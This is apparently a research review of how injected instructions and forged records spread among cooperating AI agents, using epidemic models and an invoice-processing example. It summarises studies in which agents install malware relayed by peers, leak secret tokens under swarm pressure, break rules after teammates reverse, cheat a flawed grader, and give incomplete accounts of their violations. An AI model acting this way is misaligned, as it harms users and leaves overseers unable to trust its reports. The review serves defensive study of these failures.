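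The infection also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Over all twelve runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. Luna was an exception, as none of its assistants infected more than three others. For the same average, uneven spread makes an outbreak less likely to take off. If every infected agent infects exactly two others, an outbreak in a large population always takes off. If one in ten infects twenty and the rest infect none, the average is still two, but nine out of ten outbreaks that begin with a single agent end there. Because the spread is concentrated, screening the most widely read documents would catch a disproportionate share of it.

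Most of the instructions that spread in the smaller simulations were fairly harmless, such as a false note that the user prefers a certain soft drink. When *Share-Borne AI Virus* used only security-critical instructions, the infection reached a fourth assistant in a chain in 8% of Luna runs, down from 24%. Finding a working attack took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for Luna. A search against Grok 4.6 ended after 571 runs because of cost, without reaching its target.

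### Systems that mix models

None of these outbreaks involved more than one model at a time, but a company may well run its readers on a cheap model and its checkers on a better one. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapt a standard tool from epidemiology to this case. They replace the single reproduction number with a matrix that has one entry for each pair of model families:

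K(a→b) = (λ(a→b) / γ(a)) × q(a→b)

Here λ(a→b) is the rate at which an infected agent of family a sends material to agents of family b, γ(a) is the rate at which infected agents of family a recover, and q(a→b) is the average probability that an agent of family b adopts what it receives. R₀ for the whole system is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections eventually multiply from one generation to the next.

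To illustrate what this adds with made-up numbers, suppose a company has many readers and many checkers, and each compromised agent compromises the following numbers of others before somebody resets it.

| | By one compromised reader | By one compromised checker |
|---|---|---|
| Readers compromised | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Checkers compromised | 2.0 | 0.4 |

An outbreak among readers alone, or checkers alone, would die out quickly because each group's R₀ of 0.4 is well below 1. Together, the two groups have an R₀ of 0.4 + √(0.5 × 2.0) = 1.4, since the infection can pass from readers to checkers and back. Testing either group on its own would miss this. If the company stops checkers from writing anything that readers later read, the 0.5 becomes zero and R₀ falls to 0.4. The company can still allow traffic from readers to checkers, which it needs for the work. An outbreak that starts with a reader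 would still compromise about seven agents on average, including the first, so a system can suffer considerable damage even when R₀ is below 1.

Wu and colleagues provide only a small part of the data needed to fill in such a matrix. In 20 scenarios, they gave agents a half-finished task in which the pending step was a prohibited action and told them to continue. Agents on four models carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% when they did a normal task from the start. The same modified Qwen model wrote all the half-finished work, so the test varies only the recipient, and it covers only one handoff. Wu and colleagues did not measure contact rates, recovery or onward transmission, and they warn against estimating R₀ from a one-step test.

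Their more useful point may be that an agent that almost never starts misbehaving on its own can still be likely to join in when another agent does. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a fleet that makes a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Making such failures rarer does not change R₀ once one has occurred.

### How far agents resemble patients

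The epidemic model treats each contact as an independent chance of infection. Agents that run on the same underlying model with similar instructions may not behave that way. A 40% success rate could mean that every agent has a 40% chance of being infected at each contact, in which case repeated contact eventually infects nearly every agent. It could also mean that 40% of the agents are always infected on contact and the rest never are, in which case the outbreak stops at 40% of the agents.

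The retries that Zhang and colleagues ran suggest that repeated attempts are only partly independent. Attacks on GLM-5 succeeded 48% of the time on the first attempt and 56% of the time within three attempts, whereas three independent attempts would have succeeded 86% of the time. For Kimi-K2.5, the rate rose from 22% to 40%, where independence predicts 53%. Some combinations of model and attack apparently keep failing however often the attacker tries, so a projection that gives every infected agent a new chance in each cycle probably overstates the final number of infections. But an attack that works on a widely used model may work on most of the agents that run it.

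Common-cause failures can also look like transmission. An observer who sees ten compromised agents might conclude that they infected one another, when all ten had read the same hostile web page. This mistake would inflate the estimated reproduction number and make separating the agents look like a remedy, when it wouldn't have helped.

Recovery also works differently in agents than in patients. Resetting a session can clear an agent's memory in seconds, but the infected document stays in the shared folder, and the agent may read it again the next day. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one line of infection stalled for 23 steps and then resumed because its documents were still circulating. This is closer to cholera in a water supply than to influenza, and the SIS model has no term for a source of infection outside the hosts. A realistic recovery rate would have to account for how quickly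 somebody finds and removes the files as well as how often the agents restart.

### What a boundary changes in the model

A boundary can reduce the number of contacts, the chance of transmission or the time an agent stays infected. Reducing contacts is the most straightforward. When Zha and Wang turned off messaging in one framework, the infection persisted in the first agent but did not spread. However, designers don't always know which contacts exist. Wu and colleagues studied an evaluation tool that runs separate tasks in isolated environments called containers, and found that two containers could exchange data over a default network that nobody had set up for that purpose. Turning off the receiving container's network stopped the exchange.

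Asking models to be careful has reduced the chance of transmission only modestly. The strongest written warnings that Zhang and colleagues tested lowered the average attack success rate from 65% to 37%. At that rate, an infected assistant that contacts five others per cycle still infects an average of 1.85 of them, enough to sustain an outbreak even if half the infected assistants recover each cycle. Lee and Tiwari found that labelling messages from other agents lowered the success rate by only 5%, but adding a second marking technique stopped every attack they tried. They wrote those attacks by hand and caution that automatically generated ones may get through.

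Enforced boundaries can reduce the chance of transmission to zero, which no ordinary epidemic parameter does. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that confines an agent's file changes to a temporary copy. With the sandbox on, Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful infections on the four models they tested, because the instruction never reached the real configuration file, regardless of the model's output. This result applies to attacks that need that file, and a flaw in the sandbox would remove the protection. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files they found on GitHub had the sandbox turned on.

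A different control, which blocked the agent from running unapproved commands, also reduced the attack's overall success rate to zero, but only by preventing the damage. The instruction still lodged in 75% of the agents, compared with 79% without the control, and 70% still passed it on, compared with 76%.

The tool gate in front of the payment tool has the same limitation. It can stop every wrongful payment without lowering R₀, because the compromised agents still write to the shared memory. Keeping the reader out of that memory would lower R₀ but would not protect a payment if the reader's summary fooled the checker and the approver directly.

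## Experiments on requests passed from one agent to another

In the invoice system, the stranger's words reach the checker through the reader, another of the company's own agents. This handoff helps the attacker if language models scrutinise requests from other agents less than requests from users or documents. Researchers have tested this by sending agents the same harmful request from different sources, and by changing what agents see the other agents in their system do.

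### The same command from a user, a document and a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents install malware on a test computer. They used 18 models, the newest from July 2025, and delivered the harmful command in different ways. In the user test, somebody typed it into the agent's prompt. In the document test, the agent came across it in white text on a white page while answering an innocent question. In the peer test, one agent read the poisoned document but couldn't run commands, so it had to ask a second agent that could.

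Seventeen of the 18 models ran the command in the user test, 15 in the document test and all 18 in the peer test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused it in the document test, and Llama 4 also refused it in the user test, but all three ran it for a peer. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security rules to other agents than to humans.

The evidence for that is weaker than a 100% success rate suggests. Only three models behaved differently depending on the source. If the source made no difference, all three would differ in the same direction by chance one time in four. Each model also faced six versions of the attack, with up to three runs of each, and was counted as vulnerable if any run succeeded. A model that ran the command only 10% of the time would have an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 independent runs. Success rates for individual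 versions are more informative. The best version of the document attack worked on 78% of the models, and the best version of the peer attack worked on all of them.

A bigger problem is that the tests varied more than the sender. In the user and document tests, the command came with a pushy message telling the model to act immediately or to ignore what it knew. In the peer test, the first agent passed on the bare command, and the second agent's entire job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. The three models may therefore have refused earlier because the message looked suspicious, or complied later because compliance was their job. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that mutual trust is the only remaining explanation because the agents' internal structure was the same throughout, but this doesn't account for the differences in wording and role. A cleaner experiment would keep the agent,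 the bare command and the job description the same, and change only the label that identifies the sender.

This distinction may matter little to a company defending itself. Hostile content can gain credibility when one agent passes it to another, even if models give no extra weight to messages from other agents. This happens in the invoice reader's summary, where the first agent removed the wording that might have exposed the attack.

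Handoffs can also weaken an attack. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing the full command line with a tool meant only for testing network connections.

| Where the command came from | Models that ran it with a full command line | Models that ran it with the network tool |
|---|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 | 3 of 3 |
| A document | 15 of 18 | 3 of 3 |
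| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 0 of 3 |

The attackers hid the harmful command in the input to the network tool. This worked when the command came from a user or a document, but in the peer test the second agent took only the network address it needed and dropped the rest. When the tool was a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the peer attack again worked on all three models. The capabilities of the receiving agent's tool therefore mattered at least as much as the source of the request. In the original user test, five models ran the command after identifying it as malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues describe the underlying flaw as "capability implies permission".

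The agents received only brief system prompts, such as a request to complete tasks efficiently and securely, so that the experiments would test the models' own defences. A company that wrote stricter instructions might get better results.

### Pressure from a swarm of agents

A test on newer models did include a strict instruction. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes how AE Studio asked nine coding agents to fix a bug in a pricing service. The models included Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each agent held a private access token and was told to keep it secret. On a forum, 24 other agents offered to help, but only if the coding agent posted its token and ran an installation script.

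Over 181 trials, the agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. If nobody on the ordinary forum asked for the token, the difference reflects the effects of both the demand and the crowd. Most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, so the averages combine models that behaved very differently.

These rates look much lower than the 100% in the malware experiment, but the two studies count differently. A model that ran the script in 24% of its trials would have a 99% chance of at least one success in 18 independent runs, which would have been enough for Lupinacci and colleagues to call it vulnerable. The newer models may still be more resistant, but the tasks and instructions differ too much to tell.

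### What happens when designers turn up the trust

In both experiments so far, somebody wanted the agent to do harm. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead studied what agents disclose to another agent with a legitimate task. One agent guards sensitive information, and another needs some of it. For example, a project manager's agent planning a budget asks for the team's personnel costs. The total would be enough, but the agent guarding the data might also send names, salaries and home addresses.

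Xu and colleagues set the guardian's trust in the other agent to 0.1 (low), 0.5 (default) or 0.9 (high) and recorded 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, with settings that included offices, deep-sea archaeology and Mars. They counted how often the guardian disclosed more than the task needed. With the AgentScope framework, the rate for a GPT model rose from 5% at low trust to 34% at the default and 41% at high trust. For Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, the rates were 5%, 22% and 71%.

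Part of this increase is built into the design. The trust setting changes the guardian's instructions on how far to believe the other agent, how strictly to check and refuse requests, and how much detail to include in its answers. An agent instructed to be less strict and more detailed will presumably disclose more, however much it trusts the other agent. The experiment shows that designers can cause leaks by relaxing these settings together, but it can't isolate trust as the cause.

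The differences between frameworks are harder to explain this way, because the frameworks mainly organise which agent speaks when. At low trust, with the same DeepSeek model and the same prompts, the guardian disclosed too much in 12% of conversations in AgentScope, 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen. Changing the framework at low trust made about as much difference as raising the trust setting from 0.1 to 0.5 in AgentScope. Higher trust also didn't increase excess disclosure in every scenario. In one AutoGen scenario, it fell from 80% at low trust to 40% at high trust.

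Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to excess disclosure 41% of the time, compared with 20% for impersonation attacks. Xu and colleagues suggest that obvious hostility makes attacks easier to detect, which would also fit the refusals in the malware experiment. For the invoice company, a plausible note about a late payment is therefore more worrying than a crude order to change an account number.

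### The cost of more cautious agents

A company could respond by making its agents less willing to share, but agents that share too little can't do their jobs. This trade-off is plausible, but the figures Xu and colleagues present as a measurement of it aren't evidence for it. They report that Llama-3-8B's task success was 5% at low trust, 22% in a condition they call no trust, and 71% at high trust. Those three numbers are the same as the model's rates of excess disclosure, and the graph they cite for task success plots disclosure. Both of the metrics they define also measure disclosure.

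They also tested two defences. One splits the sensitive information among several guardians, so that a set number of them must cooperate to reconstruct it. The other trains the guardian in confidentiality and adds a supervising agent that can trim or block an answer before it is sent. The table shows the share of conversations with excess disclosure.

| Model and defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
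|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no defence | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, split information | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, supervising agent | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B, split information | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervising agent | 9% | 24% | 36% |

Both defences help a lot at high trust, especially for the smaller model. At the other two settings, both made Llama-3-8B slightly worse. Splitting the information increased exposure at low trust, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the extra messages between guardians. Their strict measure counts these messages as slight exposure even when they contain no personal data. A company that already runs its agents at low trust would get little or no benefit from either defence, while adding messages and delay.

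Even with a defence, the guardian disclosed too much in more than a third of conversations at high trust. One reason is that the supervisor is another language model reading the same conversation, so it may misjudge the same request. Splitting the information among guardians is closer to an enforced boundary, provided each guardian can't access the other pieces.

### Arguments from teammates and examples from teammates

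An experiment published in October 2026 found that an agent was less likely to break a rule when a teammate argued for breaking it, the opposite of what we would expect if agents simply deferred to their peers. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes how Check Point, a security company, put an agent on a simulated finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The agent needed a file from that folder for its report, so to obey the rule it had to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read updates from ten teammates on a shared board. The researchers wrote all the teammates' messages in advance, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times while changing one thing.

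Without any persuasion, the agent opened the folder in 33% of runs. When teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied and claimed that several of them had already read the file, the rate fell to 11%. An argument that opening the folder would do less harm than leaving three tickets blocked lowered it to 9%. When a teammate that had helped earlier asked for a favour in return, the rate was 17%. The agent answered one argument by calling the rule "categorical".

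Examples had the opposite effect. The teammates first agreed to obey the rule, then posted that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. One reversal raised the violation rate from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, which had its own baseline, the rate was 44% with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like new information, whereas advocacy from the beginning looks like pressure. That is plausible, but the reversing teammates also didn't urge the agent to follow them, which could account for the difference instead. Hearing that others had opened the file can't explain it, since the insistent teammates made the same claim. A test with teammates who opened the folder from the start, without urging anyone to follow, would help separate the two explanations.

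The agent's own account did not help detect the influence. In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, it never mentioned a teammate as a reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of them, and otherwise cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. In one run, it posted that "all agents confirm restriction is explicit", then opened the folder after those agents reversed. An investigator who read only this agent's log would see an unexplained violation, and would need the messages the agent had received, in order, to find the likely cause.

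All of these rates come from one model in one scenario, which the researchers tuned so that the agent broke the rule about half the time. They chose that rate to leave room for its behaviour to move in either direction. An agent that almost never opens the folder on its own might be much harder to sway.

Peers can also change what an agent reports without changing what it works out. *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One*, by alphasignalai, summarises a Waterloo study that exposed GPT-5.4 to simulated auditors. With two auditors present on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, the model derived the correct answer in its reasoning but then gave the group's wrong one in 74% of trials. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 23%. On another benchmark, naming one auditor in the prompt reduced accuracy from 98% to 10%, but the model mostly disengaged from the task rather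 than copying a false consensus. A drop in accuracy around peers is therefore not enough to show that an agent is conforming.

### Eighty agents over sixteen days

Most of these experiments last for one task. Emergence AI, an American company, ran a much longer one in mid-2026, with eight simulated towns of ten agents each. The agents earned money, voted, wrote to each other and kept memories from day to day. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on several. According to Inc. Russia, most towns lasted 16 days and the mixed one lasted 21.

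The researchers attacked the towns with malicious instructions, a false announcement and a tool that exposed other agents' private memories. Techno-Science reports that none of the eight towns withstood all three attacks. The eight include the town running on Grok 4.3, which collapsed before it could face all three because all its agents ran out of energy on the fourth day.

In the other seven towns, agents recognised the malicious instructions as dangerous and warned their neighbours. Some still interacted with the content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious address again about 46 hours after the attack had ended, which the researchers would have missed if they had stopped watching after a day. This late attempt suggests that a warning in a group chat is a poor substitute for deleting the address from every agent's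 memory and blocking access to it.

The attack on the towns only partly tested whether agents trust a neighbour more than a stranger. The first malicious message came from an unknown sender, and a similar one later appeared to come from another resident. Because the order was fixed, some agents may already have been warned when the second message arrived. A fair comparison would need to reverse the order in some towns.

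On the tenth day, a forged memo from the town's administrator announced that humans were preparing a law to shut the agents down. In every affected town, some agents acted on it or repeated it before checking. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed an act to preserve its heritage. Several agents in the DeepSeek town checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to refute it publicly. Since all the agents received the memo at the same time, their first reactions are a common-cause failure and do not show that agents persuaded each other. The false version's continued circulation after the correction is better evidence that it spread between agents.

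With one town per model, the differences between towns could easily be due to chance. Every town that survived long enough faced the same sequence of attacks, so there was no undisturbed town for comparison. The experiment is more useful for finding failures that shorter tests miss than for estimating how common those failures are.

### Scripted teammates and live ones

Scripted teammates make an experiment repeatable, but they can't react. If the agent on the finance team had objected to the first reversal, the other nine would still have followed their script. Real teammates might have gone back to their original position, argued, or reported the violation.

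Check Point ran a follow-up using messages from agents that had actually broken the rule, and found them as influential as the scripted ones. The effect therefore probably didn't depend on how the researchers worded the messages. The follow-up doesn't show how often a live team would produce eight reversals.

The rate at which agents break a rule on their own probably matters a great deal. If ten teammates each break it independently 44% of the time, four or five will do so on average, and an eleventh agent watching them would be in roughly the position that produced a 74% violation rate. If each breaks it only 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten does, and the eleventh sees no bad example to follow. Making individual agents more reliable could therefore do more good in a group than it would for a single agent. But this calculation assumes that the measured effect applies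 to other rules and models, which nobody has established.

Live agents have had opportunities to follow bad examples too. Laurmaa's experiment was prompted by an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in that incident had discovered a way to communicate. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a more controlled case. The agents worked on 71 problems and could use a public board, direct messages and a shared library. The system added every submission that passed the grader to the library, where all the agents could study it. The grader had a flaw that let some wrong submissions through, and nothing else enforced the ban on cheating. The 14% rate is far below Check Point's 98%, but the agent in the finance team had no honest way to finish its report. The DeepMind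 agents could succeed honestly, and had solved 37 of the problems in the first hour.

The findings on teammates' behaviour matter for the invoice company's plan to have two of three approvers sign each payment. If the approvers post their decisions on a shared board, one that has refused to sign may see a colleague withdraw its objection and do the same. Both signatures on the payment would then be genuine, but only one would reflect an independent judgement. The company can remove this particular influence by hiding each approver's decision from the others until all three have voted.

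## Experiments that put a weaker agent in the system

Reading invoices is bulk work, so the invoice company could save money by running the reader on a cheap model and keeping an expensive one for the approver. If the weakest-component claim is right, the whole system would then be only as secure as the cheap reader, and the better approver would add no protection.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) reports the most direct test of this. It measures how often a strong model accepts a forged record when it reads the files itself, how often a cheaper model does, and how often the strong model does when it must rely on the cheaper model's report.

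### A forged file among genuine ones

In each trial, the agent answers a question about one of 180 invented facts, such as who designed a treaty in a made-up story, so it can't answer from memory. It chooses between two names that both appear in the files. One genuine file gives the right answer and stays in place throughout.

Wang and Mannby then add forgeries of several kinds. The "gloss" is a note, signed by a senior archivist, claiming that people have misread the genuine record. The "correction" is a notice that somebody has amended that record. "Volume" repeats the false version in several documents. "Stacked" combines all three, with five forged documents in a store of 35. A careful reader could detect the forgeries because they are older than the record they supposedly correct and lack the catalogue line that every genuine record has.

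The tests ran in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in a small program that Wang and Mannby wrote. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the cheaper sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper sub-agent was GPT-5.6 Terra. A wrong answer counted only if the agent had answered correctly without the forgery. As a control, some trials used a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator. The table shows errors out of 180, with a dash where there was no test.

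| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model relying on the weaker one | Strong model relying on an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
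| Codex, volume | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The last column shows that delegation alone didn't cause the errors. Delegating over a store with no forgeries also caused none in either product. A weaker reader can make a system much less secure. In Wang and Mannby's own program, five pairings with a weaker sub-agent failed in 553 of 900 trials, while three pairings of equals failed in 11 of 540.

### Does the system sink to the level of its weakest reader?

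Wang and Mannby conclude that an agentic system is only as safe as its weakest agent. The gloss results come fairly close to that, with 20 errors for the pair in Claude Code and 22 for Haiku alone. The stacked result does not, with 75 errors for the pair and 136 for Haiku alone. On a scale from 0% (the pair does as well as the strong model) to 100% (it does as badly as the weak one), the pair is at 90% for the gloss in Claude Code, 76% for the gloss in Codex and 55% for the stacked forgery.

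One possible reason is that Haiku passed on some of the clues. In the stacked trials, 96 of its 180 reports mentioned that the forged record lacked proper provenance. Opus 5 erred in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where the report left this out. But Wang and Mannby found no clear link of this kind with the gloss, and the omissions were not assigned at random, so the reports may have differed in other ways.

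The pair and the weak reader also failed on partly different facts. Of the 22 facts on which the gloss fooled Haiku alone, the pair failed on five, and it failed on another 15 that Haiku had got right. In Codex, the pair failed on 20 of the 58 facts that the weak reader got wrong and on 24 others. With the stacked forgery, it failed on 57 of the weak reader's 136 failures and on 18 other facts, almost exactly the overlap that chance would produce.

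Part of this mismatch is noise, since repeating a measurement on the same fact gave a different outcome 13% of the time. The weak model's job also changed, from choosing between two names when alone to summarising the files for an orchestrator that had written its instructions. Testing a weak model alone may therefore give a rough estimate of how often a system will fail, but a poor prediction of which cases it will fail on.

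In some conditions, the attack succeeded without a weak agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, reading alone, accepted the forged correction on 172 of 180 facts. When Wang and Mannby removed both clues from the correction, Opus 5 failed on 175 facts alone and on 173 with Haiku's help. Their headline figure of two errors in 1,080 trials for strong models reading alone covers only the forgeries that those models resisted. Most of the harm from a weak reader comes from forgeries that a careful reader would catch and a careless one would miss. Wang and Mannby deliberately built forgeries of this type, which is a sensible way to detect the effect but doesn't show how often a real attacker's document would be like this.

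The experiments also forced the strong model to delegate, by removing Opus 5's file tools in Claude Code and instructing GPT-5.6 Sol to use a sub-agent in Codex. In ordinary use, however, an orchestrator can open a suspicious file itself. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where checking a claim takes a single search command. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, where review is usually lighter than at the main conference, so an independent replication would be valuable.

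Which agent is weakest also depends on the attack. In a simulated comparison of 18 models, those that best resisted a peer's unsupported claim tended to be the worst at resisting a forged document. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the forged document's version and never accepted the peer's claim, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, accepted the forged version 8% of the time and the peer's claim 51% of the time. *PlanFlip* (2026) found that more capable models were more vulnerable to instructions injected while a system is planning its work. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 68% of the time, although DeepSeek-R1 resisted them all. Replacing the weakest agent might therefore improve a system's defence against one attack while weakening it against another.

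How a message arrives also affects whether a model accepts it. The malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues changed the wording and the agent's role along with the sender, whereas Wang and Mannby kept the text of a false report identical. Models adopted the report in 102 of 120 trials when it came as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. Models may therefore trust the result of a delegated task more than a peer's message, which would be unwarranted if an outsider supplied the content of both.

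### An aggregator with nothing to check

Wang and Mannby also simulated a chain of three agents. An attacker argues a worker into a wrong answer, the worker writes a report, and an aggregator uses the report to give the final answer. They tried five aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregators repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. With an honest worker, they made no errors in 780 trials. When the aggregators received the original source record along with the fooled worker's report, they again made no errors in 780 trials.

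The aggregators had seen neither the attack nor the source, the fact was invented, and the report was their only evidence, so the figure of 751 doesn't show that they were gullible. A very careful person would probably have given the same answer. The useful comparison is between the same models without the source, when they were wrong nearly every time, and with it, when they were never wrong.

Access to the original evidence can matter more than the number of agents. Suppose an agent that reads invoices writes "supplier has changed its bank details, finance director confirmed" after reading a genuine letter, and writes the same sentence after reading a forged one. Agents that see only this sentence can't tell the two cases apart, however many of them there are. One cheap checker with access to the supplier records could catch the forgery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes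 a similar point about orchestrators, which can contain a worker's error by comparing workers against independent evidence, or spread an error by sending the same false premise to all of them.

Access to the source can protect weak models too. In another of Wang and Mannby's simulations, a supposed expert who cited a source tried to persuade Haiku 4.5 to abandon correct answers. The expert succeeded on 112 of 180 facts when Haiku couldn't see the original passage, and on none when Haiku could. Twelve of the thirteen models in that test made no errors when they could see the passage. The exception, GPT-3.5-turbo, failed on half the facts.

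But Haiku also had access to the genuine record in the file store, where the stacked forgery fooled it 136 times. There it had to find the record and recognise it as more trustworthy than the forgeries around it. Access to a genuine record works as a defence only if the agent knows which source to believe and the attacker can't write to that source. A supplier database with restricted editing rights meets these conditions much better than a shared folder.

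Making a verifier suspicious may also help. In a test in a real coding agent, the baseline was 15 errors in 40 trials. Errors fell to three when a verifier required the sub-agent to quote the original record, to one when a verifier was told only that the store might be unreliable, and to zero when the orchestrator was told to read the record itself. With 40 trials each, the difference between one error and three means little. A sceptical verifier may also reject sound reports, which a count of accepted forgeries doesn't measure.

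### Letting later agents see the original problem

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, kept the agents the same and varied their access to the evidence. Four agents worked in sequence to solve 120 mathematical word problems, and each normally saw only the previous agent's message. The researchers inserted a wrong intermediate result at the first stage, then showed the original problem to one, two or all three of the later agents.

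With Qwen3-14B, 21% of the final answers were right when no later agent saw the problem, 53% when the next agent saw it, and 60% when two or all three did. Most of the benefit came from giving the problem to the first agent that received the bad message. Accuracy also rose with the three other models tested. To rule out a longer prompt as the cause, Bu and colleagues replaced words in the problem with blanks, and the benefit shrank as they replaced more words.

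Another experiment added an inspector, an agent that looks for mistakes. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher with an inspector that could see the original problem than with one that couldn't. On the two Qwen models, the inspector that couldn't see the problem didn't change the outcome of any question. In pipelines with no fault to find, it lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 points on Llama-3.1-8B. An inspector without evidence can be worse than none because it sometimes "corrects" work that was right.

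Passing along every earlier message did not work as well as passing along the problem, because the message history contained the fault but not the problem itself. On all four models, a faulty pipeline kept no larger a share of its normal accuracy with the full history than with the previous message alone.

These experiments used fairly small open models without extended reasoning, on questions with a definite answer. The fault was a fixed mistake, and Bu and colleagues caution that their results don't apply to an adversary who chooses where and how to attack. The pipeline was also a questionable choice for these problems, because even with no fault, Qwen3-14B got 57% of them right as a four-agent pipeline and 83% when it answered them directly.

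Access to the task may also explain why an inspector agent succeeded in an earlier experiment. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made the coder in a three-agent programming team introduce subtle errors, and the team's score fell from 76% to 43%. Adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages raised the score to 74%. Also instructing the agents to challenge each other raised it to 75%, recovering 96% of the loss. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Bu and colleagues point out that the inspector could read the chat history and therefore had the original task, so the experiment couldn't separate the value of another reviewer from the value of the evidence it could see.

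### Harm hidden by dividing the work

A system can also lose security when all its agents run on the same model. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) use "weak links" to mean design flaws, such as when the other agents ignore a planner's refusal. They gave harmful tasks to GPT-4o working alone and to teams of GPT-4o agents built with different frameworks. The table shows how often a single agent and two of the teams, both with an orchestrator, completed the harmful task.

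| Type of task | Single agent | Magentic-One team | LangGraph team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running dangerous code | 63% | 84% | 53% |
| Malicious instructions added to a harmless request | 82% | 93% | 76% |
| Harmful tasks on websites | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Openly harmful requests to use tools | 57% | 29% | 19% |

The Magentic-One team did worse than the single agent on two types of task and better on the other two, while the LangGraph team did better on all four. Both teams and the single agent used GPT-4o, so differences in model strength can't explain these results.

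Arora and colleagues attribute part of the problem to splitting tasks into small instructions. Magentic-One's orchestrator tells its web agent to open a site or click a button, and the web agent can't see what the clicks are for. In the website tasks, 66% of Magentic-One's attempts went ahead without any agent objecting, compared with 30% for LangGraph, which gives its sub-agents larger pieces of work.

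This explanation is plausible, but the paper's breakdown suggests another. LangGraph's planner stopped 52% of the website tasks, while Magentic-One's stopped 3%. In both systems, sub-agents stopped about a third of the tasks that got past the planner. If small instructions had kept sub-agents from recognizing the tasks they should stop, Magentic-One's should have stopped a smaller share. But LangGraph's stricter planner had probably already removed the most obvious cases, leaving its sub-agents with harder ones, so small instructions may still have had an effect. A language model classified all these outcomes, and its mistakes could also affect the breakdown.

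When Arora and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller Qwen3-30B, LangGraph's planner stopped 43% of the openly harmful requests, down from 79%, but its sub-agents stopped 38%, up from 5%. The share that met no objection barely changed, from 16% to 15%. Here the sub-agents made up for the weaker planner, contrary to the weakest-component claim. They did not do so on dangerous code, where 90% of the tasks went through the same system without an objection.

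### When honest agents outvote a faulty one

In the file-store tests, all the evidence passed through one reader. If several agents each examine the question, a faulty agent has only one vote among several. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared plain voting with debate, in which the agents discuss the question first. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on ethics questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The misinformed agent disagreed more often, which gave it more chances to change another agent's answer, but it wasn't unusually persuasive. Debate helped only when most of the agents were misinformed, in which case a plain vote tends to favor their answer.

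Honest agents can also make a weaker agent more accurate. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) put four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary in a group. "Byzantine" describes a component that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying. In each round, every agent scored the answers it received, discarded up to three that it rated below its own, and revised its answer. On 500 mathematics problems, the weak agents' accuracy rose from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the strong agents' rose from 68% to about 71%.

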